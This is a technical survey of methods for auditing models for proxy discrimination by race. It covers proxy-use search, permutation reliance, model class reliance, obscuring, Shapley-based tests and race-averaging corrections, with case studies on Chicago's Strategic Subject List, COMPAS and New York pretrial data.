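The search algorithm goes through every expression in the program's code. In a decision tree, these include each test, such as "age ≤ 31", and each branch below a test. For each expression, the algorithm does the following:

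1. It calculates the expression's result for everyone in a dataset and tabulates the results against race, which gives the association.
2. It swaps results between random pairs of people and counts how often the decision changes, which gives the influence.
3. It reports the expression if both numbers reach their thresholds.

Under the sampling bound that Datta and colleagues use, about 18,400 random pairs are enough to estimate influence to within 0.01 of its true value with 95% confidence, however large the dataset is. The number of expressions to test is a bigger problem, because any subset of the terms in a logistic regression could be a proxy, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features.

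A person then has to judge each proxy the search finds, because some are acceptable. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper by the same team, a model that predicted students' grades contained a proxy for alcohol use. The proxy tested whether the student spent little time studying, which is plainly relevant to grades.

The companion paper also shows why deleting a proxy may not be enough. The team trained a decision tree to predict income from the UCI Adult census data without using marital status. Their search found that the feature recording family relationships was a strong proxy for marital status. When they deleted that feature and retrained, the new tree combined age, sex and capital losses into another proxy, with an association and an influence of 0.1 each. Instead of deleting a feature, the team's repair algorithm replaces a small part of the program with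 a constant. In a test with planted proxies, repairing the more influential ones changed more of the model's predictions.

For their test involving race, Datta and colleagues used the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2009. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, had promoted nobody after the exam because too few minority candidates qualified, and a group of test-takers sued and won. Datta and colleagues wrote the promotion rule as a decision tree, with one branch for lieutenants and one for captains. The whole tree had an association with race of 0.044, while the branches had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. They argue that this difference reveals what the case was about, since almost everyone who qualified was white. Such small differences among 118 people are weak evidence for that claim.

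### Why the wording of the program matters

Two programs can make the same decision for every possible person and still differ in whether they have proxy use. This looks like a flaw, but Datta and colleagues prove that any definition that considers only inputs and outputs must violate at least one of four reasonable requirements:

- **Explicit use:** if race is an input and changing it can change the output, the model has proxy use of race.
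- **Preprocessing:** if a model has proxy use, it still does after someone replaces one of its inputs with a calculation that always gives the same value.
- **Dummy:** adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- **Independence:** if the inputs are independent of race, the model does not have proxy use of race.

The proof uses three yes-or-no variables: race Z, a fair coin flip X that is independent of race, and Y, which is "yes" when X and Z differ (Y = X ⊕ Z). Any two of these variables are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

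1. Take the model Y ⊕ Z. Race affects its output, so it has proxy use by the explicit use requirement.
2. Add X as an ignored input. By the dummy requirement, the model still has proxy use.
3. Replace Y with X ⊕ Z, which always has the same value. By the preprocessing requirement, the model still has proxy use.
4. The model is now X ⊕ Z ⊕ Z. The two Zs cancel, so the output is always X. The model ignores race, and by the dummy requirement race can be removed from its inputs.
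5. The remaining model simply outputs a coin flip, yet it supposedly has proxy use of race. This contradicts the independence requirement.

Datta and colleagues chose to examine the program as written. "X ⊕ Z ⊕ Z" contains race (Z) and "X" does not, so their method can reach different verdicts on the two even though they always give the same output.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses formal logic to reach a related result. If a proxy for the protected attribute exists, two decision processes can agree on every realistic person even though one of them counts as biased. The bank's explicit and inferred rules are such a pair. Only one of them has race as an input, and they differ only for people who cannot exist in the bank example, such as a white applicant living in b1.

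When a test judges a program's text, a developer can change the result by rewriting the program. Datta and colleagues say their method does not cover developers who try to evade it.

### A version for linear regression

A linear regression model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results: Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. The original search for proxy use is too slow for these models, so *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) adapted proxy use to them.

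In their version, the intermediate calculations are called components. A component keeps some fraction of each term:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

Allowing fractions matters because half of one term plus all of another may track race better than either term alone or their full sum.

Association is the squared correlation between the component and race:

Asc(P, Z) = Cov(P, Z)² / [Var(P) × Var(Z)]

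Features can combine into a stronger proxy under this measure too. Suppose each of two features equals race plus its own random noise, and the noise varies as much as race does. Each feature then has an association of 0.5 with race, but their sum has one of 0.67 because the noise partly averages out.

Influence is the component's variance as a share of the model's variance:

Infl(P) = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

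Yeom and colleagues measure a component's influence with the same swapping experiment as before. Because a regression model outputs a number instead of a yes or no, they average the squared change in the output when the component takes its value from another random person. This average is twice the component's variance. Influence is scaled so that the whole model's is 1, but a component's can be higher if other terms cancel out part of its effect.

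Geometrically, each variable in the search is an arrow whose length represents how much the variable varies. The angle between two arrows represents their correlation, with a smaller angle for a stronger positive correlation. Components that meet the association threshold lie inside a cone around the race arrow or a matching cone pointing the opposite way. Each cone includes every arrow within 77 degrees of its axis when the threshold ε is 0.05, but only those within 23 degrees when ε is 0.85. The computer looks for the longest arrow that is both a possible component and inside a cone. If that arrow's influence is less than δ, the model does not have proxy use.

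Finding the longest arrow exactly can be hard, and the solver sometimes stops early. Yeom and colleagues therefore also solve an easier problem, replacing the length of the combined arrow with the total length of the arrows that make it up. The total is never shorter, so it is an upper limit on influence. If the limit is below δ, there is no proxy use. If it is above δ, there may or may not be. Each search took less than a second.

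### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago Police Department used a model called the Strategic Subject List to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. Its eight inputs included age, previous arrests for violent offenses and gang membership. Its creator claimed that it avoided variables that could lead to discrimination.

Yeom and colleagues had the inputs and scores but not the model, so they trained a linear regression to reproduce the scores, and it explained about 80% of their variation. They then searched the regression for proxies, using the records of 290,085 Black and white people.

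| Association threshold (ε) | Equivalent correlation | Highest influence found | Upper limit on influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 0.07 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

The exact search stopped early at 0.04 and 0.05. At 0.05 it found a component with an influence of 0.007, while the approximate search found one with 0.008.

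Nearly all of the model's variation can come from a component that is very weakly correlated with race, but components with a correlation above about 0.2 have almost no influence. Yeom and colleagues consider this consistent with the creator's claim. The result seems solid for their reconstruction, since even the upper limit is only 0.05. It is less certain for the police department's own model, because the 20% of the variation that the reconstruction misses could include something that tracks race. The associations also describe only the people in the dataset, so this test would not detect any effect of race on who was put on the list.

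### Exempting a feature

Sometimes the use of a feature is justified even though it is associated with race. Yeom and colleagues let the analyst name one such feature as exempt. A proxy is then acceptable if it meets two conditions:

- It stops being a proxy when the exempt feature is removed.
- Its association with race is not much higher than the exempt feature's own association. The analyst decides how much higher is acceptable.

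The second condition is needed because a feature that seems harmless can make an exempt feature more informative about race. Suppose the exempt feature equals race plus some noise, and another feature measures that noise and is unrelated to race. Removing the exempt feature leaves only noise, so the first condition holds. But a model with both features can subtract the noise and recover race exactly.

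In the Chicago data, gang membership was more strongly associated with race than any other input. Yeom and colleagues thought it a good candidate for exemption because it is a plausible cause of involvement in violence. With gang membership exempt, every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033, so this one feature seems to account for much of the proxy use. Whether the exemption is reasonable depends on how the police decided who was a gang member. If they applied the label more readily to Black people, the exemption would excuse the kind of proxy the search is meant to find.

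### Predicting violent crime

The same team also built a deliberately naive model of violent crime rates from the public Communities and Crime dataset, which covers 1,994 US communities and combines 1990 census data with 1995 FBI crime data. The team removed variables that directly measured race or had missing data, which left 90 inputs. The protected attribute was the percentage of a community's residents who were Black minus the percentage who were white.

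The search found much stronger proxies than in Chicago. One component used 58 of the 90 inputs and had an association of at least 0.85 with race and an influence of 0.34 on the model's output. The single input most strongly associated with race had an association of only 0.73, so checking one input at a time would have underestimated the strength of the proxy. Exempting any single variable made little difference because other variables could take its place.

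Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so it varied 14.5 times as much as the model's predictions did. Other terms in the model canceled most of this variation. It is debatable whether the model relies on such a component in any important sense. When two inputs are nearly identical, a regression can give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one. Each term then looks very influential, although together they barely affect the prediction. Very high influence scores may therefore reflect how the regression divided its weights more than they reflect race.

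Yeom and colleagues also say that the model "amplifies" racial bias, because its predictions had an association of 0.65 with race while actual crime rates had an association of 0.48. This is not good evidence of amplification, because the association formula divides by the variation in the predictions or outcomes, and regression predictions vary less than the outcomes they are fitted to. The association can therefore be higher for the predictions than for the outcomes even if the predicted racial difference is no larger than the real one.

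### Thresholds and scattered proxies

Neither version of the method has a natural cutoff. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting ε or δ much above 0.05, because an association of 0.05 already corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. They suggest choosing δ by comparing it with the influence of individual inputs. Datta and colleagues describe the choice of cutoff as a value judgment and suggest that reviewers start with proxies that score highly on both measures.

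The two versions also need different thresholds. For two evenly split yes-or-no variables, a squared correlation of 0.05 equals a normalized mutual information of only about 0.02, so an auditor who used 0.05 for both would test the linear model more strictly.

A more serious weakness is that the search can miss many weak proxies even if their combined effect is large. Datta and colleagues acknowledge this, and it could happen with the masked bank. Suppose there are 50 white and 50 Black zip codes of equal size, and the data has a separate yes-or-no column for each zip code. The program checks the 50 Black zip codes one at a time. It accepts applicants who live in one of them only if their interest is low, and all other applicants only if their interest is high.

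The decisions are the same as under the original masked rule. But each check's association with race is only 0.009 and its influence is 0.015, and the branches below the checks have no association with race, so the search would report nothing with both thresholds at 0.05. It would find the proxy if the programmer had written the 50 checks as one long "or" condition. The linear version handles scattered proxies better because a component can include any number of terms, but it works only for models that add up their features.

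### Looking for proxies inside language models

Scattered proxies are a particular concern in neural networks, which spread information over thousands or millions of internal values. Datta and colleagues noted that their programming language could express a deep network, but that the program would be far too large to search. They left such models to future work.

Several recent studies apply the same two conditions to language models, although they test selected parts instead of searching the whole model. Researchers often measure association by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts race from the model's internal activity. They measure influence by altering that activity and checking whether the output changes.

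In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for neurons (individual internal units) that track race and tested whether changing them altered the output. They studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1. They trained probes to identify the racial group that a text was about, then searched the last few layers for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe. Some of these neurons corresponded to explicit labels such as "Black" and "African", and others to proxies, including a neuron in Llama linked to Chinese surnames such as Huang and Wang. When they pushed selected neurons strongly in the negative direction, some biased predictions changed, but substantial effects remained. They conclude that the models' sensitivity to race is distributed across many units. Testing one part at a time works worst in this situation.

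In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave small models made-up applicant profiles in which only the name suggested race. Google's Gemma 2B admitted 26% more white than Black applicants. Nguyen and Tan located a "race subspace", a set of directions in the model's internal activity that carries racial information, and replaced each applicant's values there with the average across races. This reduced the bias by 37% to 57%, which shows that the subspace influenced decisions. But the subspace did not fully explain how the model used race, and changing the prompt's format could change how the model represented race.

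A strong association inside a language model is a poor guide to how much it affects the output. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that many demographic differences in models' internal estimates of a user's expertise did not appear in their outputs. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found something similar when Mistral-7B predicted how demographic groups would answer survey questions. The distances between groups inside the model best matched the real differences in their answers when the groups were defined by age or political party, but altering individual layers did not reliably change the predictions for those groups. Altering layers had the clearest effect for a type of group that the model represented relatively poorly. Changing the entire identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error.

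Measuring association is also harder than it is in a decision tree, because a probe's score depends on the texts the auditor chooses. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes a gender probe with a perfect AUC of 1.0 on sentences that all mention gender. With the same model, the probe's AUC falls to 0.70 on a realistic collection where about 70% of sentences mention no demographic attribute, and to 0.55, barely better than guessing, on a small sample with even fewer mentions. An auditor who saw only the last result might wrongly conclude that the model does not encode gender.

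### Who can use these methods

All of these methods require the model's code or weights, or a good reconstruction like the one Yeom and colleagues built for Chicago. Datta and colleagues suggest that internal auditors or trusted third parties run the analysis, to ease concerns about intellectual property. The auditor also needs data on people's race, or imputed race if the company never collected it. Researchers who can only submit inputs and observe outputs need a different way to measure reliance.

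## How can reliance be measured without opening the model?

An auditor who can run a model but cannot inspect it has to alter the inputs and record how the outputs change. The simplest alteration is to shuffle a feature. To find out how much a credit model relies on income, the auditor randomly shuffles incomes among the applicants and runs the model again. The incomes have the same spread as before, but they no longer carry information about the applicants they are assigned to. If the predictions get much worse, the model relies on income. Datta and colleagues made the same kind of swap inside a program, and researchers who study language models similarly swap names in a prompt.

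### Shuffling one feature

Vebman (2023), in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*, defines permutation reliance with two averages:

b = E[ L(Y, f(X₁, X₂)) ]

r = E[ L(Y, f(X₁′, X₂)) ]

X₁ is the feature of interest, X₂ is all the other features, and X₁′ is the value of X₁ taken from another person chosen at random. L is a loss, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the actual decision Y. The baseline b is the average loss on the real data, and r is the average loss after shuffling, when X₁′ replaces X₁. Vebman compares decision-makers by the difference r − b.

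Vebman wanted to study human decision-makers, who cannot be asked to decide the same case again with one fact changed. The solution is to fit a model that predicts a person's decisions and then shuffle that model's inputs.

The main example is how often US Supreme Court Justices interrupt the lawyers arguing before them. Vebman used transcripts since 1982, split into 677,294 exchanges between one Justice and one lawyer. For each of 21 Justices, a regression predicted interruptions per 1,000 words from the lawyer's gender, the lawyer's experience and whether the Justice later voted for the lawyer's side. Ten Justices interrupted women significantly more than men, and one, Lewis Powell, interrupted them less. The median rate was 6.8 interruptions per 1,000 words, and for 12 Justices the effect of gender was less than one.

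Gender is a yes-or-no feature and experience is a number of court appearances, so their regression weights cannot show which matters more. Reliance puts them on the same scale. Eleven Justices relied most on gender, seven on whether they agreed with the lawyer's side, and three on experience.

These rankings are rough. Some reliance estimates were negative, which is impossible for a perfect predictor, so the regressions must have fitted those Justices' behavior imperfectly. Reliance also has no direction, so interrupting women less counts the same as interrupting them more. For a linear model, r − b equals twice the squared weight times the feature's variance, so a Justice who treats women very differently from men but seldom hears from women will get a low score.

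In a made-up admissions rule from the same paper, race has twice the weight of sex, but the rule relies more on sex. It admits only applicants of one race and one sex who score at least 6 out of 10 on a test. Shuffling race can only affect the 30% of applicants who are of the favored sex, while shuffling sex can affect the 50% who are of the favored race. By my calculation from the rule's stated probabilities, shuffling race changes about 13% of decisions and shuffling sex about 18%.

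### Why shuffling race misses its proxies

Suppose a lender's model uses zip code but not race. Shuffling the race column doesn't change the model's predictions, so its reliance on race is zero, even if the lender is redlining.

Fitting a model of the lender's decisions with race as an input does not solve the problem. Vebman proves that, with squared loss and the best possible predictor, r equals b exactly when race adds nothing to the prediction once the other features are known. For yes-or-no decisions, this is a fairness condition called conditional statistical parity, which requires that approval rates not differ by race among people who are alike in every other feature. If zip code is one of those features, redlining satisfies the condition.

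The auditor could shuffle zip code instead. This would show that the model relies on zip code, but the score would combine zip code's information about race with unrelated information, such as local house prices.

Shuffling can also create people who do not exist, such as a white applicant in a zip code where everyone is Black. Vebman's definition excludes such cases because nobody can estimate how a decision-maker treats people who never appear. A working model would still return a number for them, but that number may mean little.

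### The range across equally accurate models

A reliance score describes one model. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) calculate model class reliance, the range of scores across all models of a given type that predict about equally well.

They define a single model's reliance as a ratio, MR = r / b. A value of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. The method then has three steps:

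1. Choose a type of model, F, and train one good example as a reference.
2. Choose a tolerance, ε, and consider every model in F whose average loss is at most ε above the reference model's.
3. Find the lowest and highest MR among those models.

The result is the interval [min MR(f), max MR(f)]. It is practical to find for linear models and some flexible regressions, but Fisher and colleagues had no general way to find it for neural networks.

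They used the method to study the COMPAS risk scores. They had no access to the tool, so they modeled its violent-crime scores for 3,373 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They set the tolerance at 10% of the loss.

| Features shuffled together | MR of the reference model | Range across models | 95% confidence interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
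| Age, number of priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Two models can therefore reproduce the scores about as well as the reference, even though one does not rely on race or sex at all and the other's loss rises by as much as 56% when those two features are shuffled. With little loss of accuracy, a developer may be able to replace a model that relies heavily on race with one that does not. But an auditor who has only a reconstruction of a secret model cannot tell from its accuracy whether it relies on the same features as the original. Yeom and colleagues, for example, reconstructed the Chicago police list with a single model, and another that fitted the scores equally well might have contained different proxies.

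Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in COMPAS scores, and a smaller one than age and criminal history. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the well-performing models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on their unmeasured proxies. They cannot test this assumption with their data.

The interval also covers race and sex together, so it does not give a figure for race alone. More importantly, it leaves out any reliance on race through criminal history, which falls under the second row of the table. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior misdemeanor convictions may act as a proxy for race, because arrest rates for minor offenses differ by race. The low numbers in the first row are therefore weak evidence that COMPAS makes little use of race-linked information.

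### Removing race from the other features

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, deal with proxies by altering every feature that could reveal race. They call a feature's effect through other features its indirect influence. To measure the indirect influence of race, the auditor does the following:

1. For each numerical feature, find its distribution within each racial group.
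2. At each percentile, take the median of the groups' values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Give each person the new value for their percentile within their own group.
4. For each categorical feature, move as few people as possible between categories until every group has the same proportions.
5. Run the original model, without retraining, on the altered data.

Suppose the median income is $40,000 for Black applicants and $60,000 for white applicants. An applicant at the median of either group is given an income of $50,000. Applicants keep their rank within their group, but income no longer reveals which group they belong to. Adler and colleagues call this "obscuring" race. The indirect influence is the resulting loss of accuracy:

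II = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the obscured data

A test of the method used artificial data in which feature A was the row number, B was twice A, and C was minus A. A decision tree that used only A classified every row correctly. The table compares the tree's accuracy after obscuring with its accuracy after shuffling, an earlier method from Henelius and colleagues.

| Feature | Accuracy after shuffling | Accuracy after obscuring |
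|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B (2 × A) | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| C (−A) | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Random numbers | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Shuffling correctly shows that the tree uses only A. Obscuring shows that it also depends on the information in B and C. The drop to 0.96 for random numbers looks like a small false positive, since the tree does not use them and they are unrelated to A.

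On the UCI Adult census data, obscuring race changed 8% of a decision tree's predictions of who had a high income, while shuffling race changed almost none. Obscuring sex changed 13%, and obscuring age 20%. Race had the least indirect influence of the 14 features.

These percentages come from a second version of the score, which counts changed predictions instead of lost accuracy. Adler and colleagues introduced it because the accuracy scores were erratic for poor models. If a model uses race-linked information badly, removing that information can improve accuracy, which makes the influence score negative. The second version avoids this problem and can be computed without knowing the true outcomes.

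The method's main weakness is that it alters one feature at a time, so Adler and colleagues cannot guarantee that it removes all information about race. In the coin-flip example from the previous section, X and Y each reveal nothing about race but together determine it. Obscuring leaves both unchanged, so a model that combines them to recover race has an indirect influence score of zero.

The score also doesn't adjust for legitimate uses of a feature. Moving incomes to the midpoint removes real differences in people's ability to repay, so any lender that considers income will show some indirect influence of race wherever incomes differ by race.

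### A learned version that scores individuals

Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Influence*, replace the feature-by-feature alterations with neural networks that process all the features together. Here is how the method would work for race:

1. An encoder compresses a person's features into a short code. A second network tries to recover race from the code, and training rewards the encoder for making it fail.
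2. A decoder takes the code and the person's race and rebuilds the original features.
3. The auditor joins the decoder to the model under audit. The combined model takes race and the code as inputs, rebuilds the features and makes a prediction from them.
4. The auditor measures the direct influence of race on the combined model.

Training the encoder minimizes a loss equal to the error in rebuilding the features minus β times the error in recovering race. A larger β puts more emphasis on removing information about race and less on keeping the rest.

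Any measure of direct influence works in the last step. Marx and colleagues use Shapley values, which divide the gap between a person's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The Shapley value of input j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of the other inputs, and n is the number of inputs. v(T) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in T are known. The formula takes the change in the expected prediction when j becomes known and averages it over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. Because each person has their own Shapley values, an auditor can estimate how much race affected one applicant's score.

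On the Adult data, Marx and colleagues found much more influence of sex with this method than with a direct audit. Their scores also varied more than those from Adler and colleagues' method, most of which were close to zero. They took this as a sign that their method was better at finding indirect influence, but it is not strong evidence, because nobody knows the true influences in that data.

The accuracy of the results depends on how well the networks perform. Marx and colleagues recommend checking three errors: how far the rebuilt features differ from the originals, how much this changes the model's predictions, and how well the second network can still recover the protected attribute. In a test with artificial data, the audit with learned networks attributed some influence to pure noise for some individuals. On the Adult data, the codes still held information about some rare feature values,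 so the audit may have missed some of those values' influence. The method can also be applied to images, but in a test on simple shapes it greatly underestimated the influence of the shape the model was trained to recognize.

### Comparing explanations between groups

Shapley values can also be compared across groups. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, say that a model achieves "equal treatment" if its Shapley values are statistically independent of the protected attribute. They test this in four steps:

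1. Calculate the Shapley values of every feature for every person, leaving out race.
2. On part of the data, train a second model, the "inspector", to predict race from these values.
3. Measure the inspector's AUC on the rest of the data.
4. Test whether the AUC is above 0.5. If it is, treatment is unequal.

A person's Shapley values add up to their prediction minus the average prediction. If the values are independent of race (equal treatment), the predictions must be too (demographic parity). The reverse is not true because differences between groups can cancel out. For example, a score might be the sum of two features. For one group, the first feature lowers the score by about 2 points and the second raises it by about 2. For the other group, the effects are reversed. Both groups can have the same distribution of scores, but a person's group can be inferred from their Shapley values.

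Mougan and colleagues found similar cases in 2014 census data from California. They trained models on four tasks and compared nine pairs of racial groups on each. The table shows how well an inspector could distinguish the groups using the predictions alone and using the Shapley values.

| Task | Groups | AUC from predictions | AUC from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutes more than 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.50 | 0.68 |
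| Had the same address a year ago | Asian and Black | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Had the same address a year ago | White and Black | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Is employed | "Other" and Black | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Is employed | White and Black | 0.54 | 0.62 |

In 16 of the 36 comparisons, the AUC from predictions was below 0.55, the cutoff Mougan and colleagues use for a demographic parity violation. The AUC from Shapley values was above 0.55 in all 36.

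In the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026), a co-author of the paper, argues that if an inspector beats chance, the model must treat groups differently. That seems too strong. As Shapley values are usually calculated, two applicants with identical features get identical values, whatever their race. The inspector can beat chance just because the groups differ in a feature the model uses. A lender that considered only income would fail the test wherever incomes differ by race.

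The AUC also does not measure how much a feature matters. If a linear model's weight on zip code falls from 10 to 0.01, the Shapley values for zip code become a thousand times smaller, but an inspector can separate the groups just as well. The AUC depends on the choice of inspector too. For one income model, it ranged from 0.63 with a decision tree to 0.82 with logistic regression.

The test doesn't require true outcomes, so *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes using it to check a deployed model's predictions before anyone acts on them.

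### When two features carry the same racial information

Real datasets often contain several features that reveal race in much the same way, and the five approaches handle this differently. Suppose a lender's data includes two copies of a neighborhood measure that is correlated with race. The table shows four linear models that all produce the same score for any given real applicant. The table's values hold if shuffling the first copy doubles the first model's loss and the models' errors are unrelated to the measure.

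| Weights on the two copies | MR, first copy shuffled | MR, second copy shuffled | MR, both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 20 and −10 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Permutation reliance depends on how the model divides weight among copies of a feature. If the model weights ten copies equally, each looks unimportant, because shuffling any one of them would raise the loss by only 1%. Shuffling all the copies together solves the problem, but the auditor has to know which features to group.

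Vebman describes a variant that shuffles a feature only among people who are alike in all the other features, as do Fisher and colleagues. Here it would give an MR of 1 for each copy in all four models, because neither copy adds information beyond the other. An auditor looking for reliance on race could wrongly conclude that there was none.

Model class reliance includes all four models because they are equally accurate. The range for the first copy runs from 1 to at least 5, and its upper end depends on how large the weights are allowed to be. This wide range correctly shows that the data does not determine which copy a model will use, but it is little help in judging how much any particular model relies on that copy.

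Obscuring race changes both copies in the same way, so all four models get the same score. In a real example, the Adult data records education both as a category and as a number. Obscuring either one left 65% of the decision tree's predictions unchanged, while shuffling the category left 98% unchanged and shuffling the number left 92% unchanged.

The method of Marx and colleagues would also give all four models the same score for race if the decoder rebuilt both copies accurately. In their test on artificial data, a model used x but not its proxies 2x and x², yet all three had the same influence when the encoding was perfect and built by hand. Each score counts the same information again, so the scores cannot be added together.

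The inspector's AUC is the same for all four models too, because it uses the Shapley values of both copies. Which copy the AUC is attributed to depends on how those values are calculated. One method gives credit only to features that the model uses, while another divides it among correlated features. For the first model in the table, the first method would attribute the AUC only to the first copy, and the second would attribute it equally to both.

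## How far do predictions move when race is first modelled and then averaged out?

The methods in the previous section alter the inputs of a finished model. An analyst can also train a second model that includes race, average race out of its predictions, and compare the results with those of a model trained without race. The difference measures how much of each prediction comes from inferring race, in the same units as the prediction, such as dollars.

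Economists call the underlying problem omitted-variable bias. If race helps predict an outcome and the analyst leaves race out of the model, features that correlate with race absorb some of its predictive power.

### A worked case

Suppose an insurer sets prices by neighborhood. In Northside, a customer from group A costs $100 a year in claims on average, and a customer from group B costs $140. The insurer's customers as a whole are 70% group A and 30% group B, but those in Northside are 20% group A and 80% group B.

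A model without race learns the average cost in Northside, which is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 140 = $132. The reference prediction weights the same two costs by the racial mix of all customers, which gives 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 140 = $112. The $20 difference comes from inferring that a Northside customer probably belongs to group B.

In general, let μ(x, z) be the expected outcome for people with features x and race z. The two predictions are:

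Race-blind: μ(x) = Σ μ(x, z) × P(z | x)

Averaged-out: h(x) = Σ μ(x, z) × P(z)

With two groups, the difference between them, or proxy effect, is a product:

μ(x) − h(x) = [μ(x, B) − μ(x, A)] × [P(B | x) − P(B)]

In Northside, the proxy effect is 40 × 0.5 = 20. It is zero if the groups have the same expected cost at x, or if x carries no information about race. It doesn't depend on how the model divides weight among duplicate features, because it concerns the whole prediction.

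If Northside has 20% of the customers and the costs are the same elsewhere, the full picture is:

| Neighborhood | Group A / group B | Race-blind | Averaged-out | Proxy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 20% / 80% | $132 | $112 | +$20 |
| Elsewhere | 82.5% / 17.5% | $107 | $112 | −$5 |

The extra $20 falls on everyone in Northside, including its group A customers.

### New York City's pretrial decisions

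Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply this reasoning to linear models that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Suppose the true relationship is Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Z, where X is a criminal record and Z is 1 for Black defendants. The direct effect of race is b₂, the difference in predicted risk between Black and white defendants with the same record. If the analyst drops Z, the weight on X becomes b₁ + b₂α, where α is the slope from a regression of Z on X and b₂α is the proxy effect.

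Their invented example has 50 Black defendants, 40 with a record, and 50 white defendants, 15 with a record. In a model with race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33.0. People with a record are 50.5 points more likely to be Black than people without one, so dropping race should add 0.505 × 33.0, or about 16.7 points, to the weight on a record. The weight rises to 70.7 points, as expected.

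| Model | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Leaves race out | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Averages race out | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.27 |

According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), Colorado's insurance regulator used a similar comparison in a 2023 draft rule, as did the Federal Trade Commission in a 2007 study of credit-based car insurance scores. The Commission concluded that the scores had little effect as a proxy for race or ethnicity.

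Yang and Dobbie propose two corrections. Their "colorblinding-inputs" model, which follows earlier work by Pope and Sydnor, includes race in training and then gives everyone the average value of race when it makes predictions. Their "minorities-as-whites" model trains only on white people and applies the resulting weights to everyone, which puts all the reference weight on one group. If group A were white, every Northside customer would pay $100 under this second model. Yang and Dobbie suggest that the second model may be preferable when biased policing has distorted the link between Black defendants' records and their future behavior.

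They tested both corrections on 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, all involving Black and white men released before trial. Ten percent of the white defendants and 16% of the Black defendants missed a court date. The inputs included age, current charge, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates, and were similar to those of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that excludes race and that at least 40 jurisdictions had adopted.

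Nearly all the inputs were correlated with race, but together they explained only 8.5% of the variation in race. All else equal, being Black added 3.5 points to the predicted risk. The proxy effect was small because it depends on both relationships. Dropping race changed the effect of a drunk-driving charge from −6.4 points to −7.2, and the effect of being ten years older from −2.6 to −2.8.

Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. They call the second correction "Blacks as whites" in this setting.

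| Defendants released | Result | Uses race | Leaves race out | Colorblinding inputs | Blacks as whites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Black share of those released | 63.61% | 69.49% | 70.40% | 70.29% |
| 50% | Missed a court date | 8.35% | 8.38% | 8.40% | 8.42% |
| 70% | Black share of those released | 69.01% | 71.83% | 72.20% | 71.75% |
| 70% | Missed a court date | 10.13% | 10.20% | 10.23% | 10.29% |
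| 90% | Black share of those released | 73.84% | 74.28% | 74.33% | 74.49% |
| 90% | Missed a court date | 12.58% | 12.61% | 12.60% | 12.90% |

Yang and Dobbie estimate that, at a 50% release rate, colorblinding would free about 1,700 more Black defendants citywide than leaving race out, and would lead to eight more missed court dates. The 0.02-point difference in their table implies a few dozen more missed dates, which is still very few.

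They call the reduction in Black detention substantial, which seems overstated. Black men made up 75.8% of the sample, so equal release rates would require them to make up the same share of releases. At a 50% release rate, their share under the race-blind model was 6.3 points lower than that, and colorblinding closed only 0.9 points of the gap. At a 70% release rate, the blacks-as-whites model released slightly fewer Black defendants than the race-blind model. It did better when the outcome was rearrest, releasing about 3,800 more Black defendants than the race-blind model at a 50% release rate.

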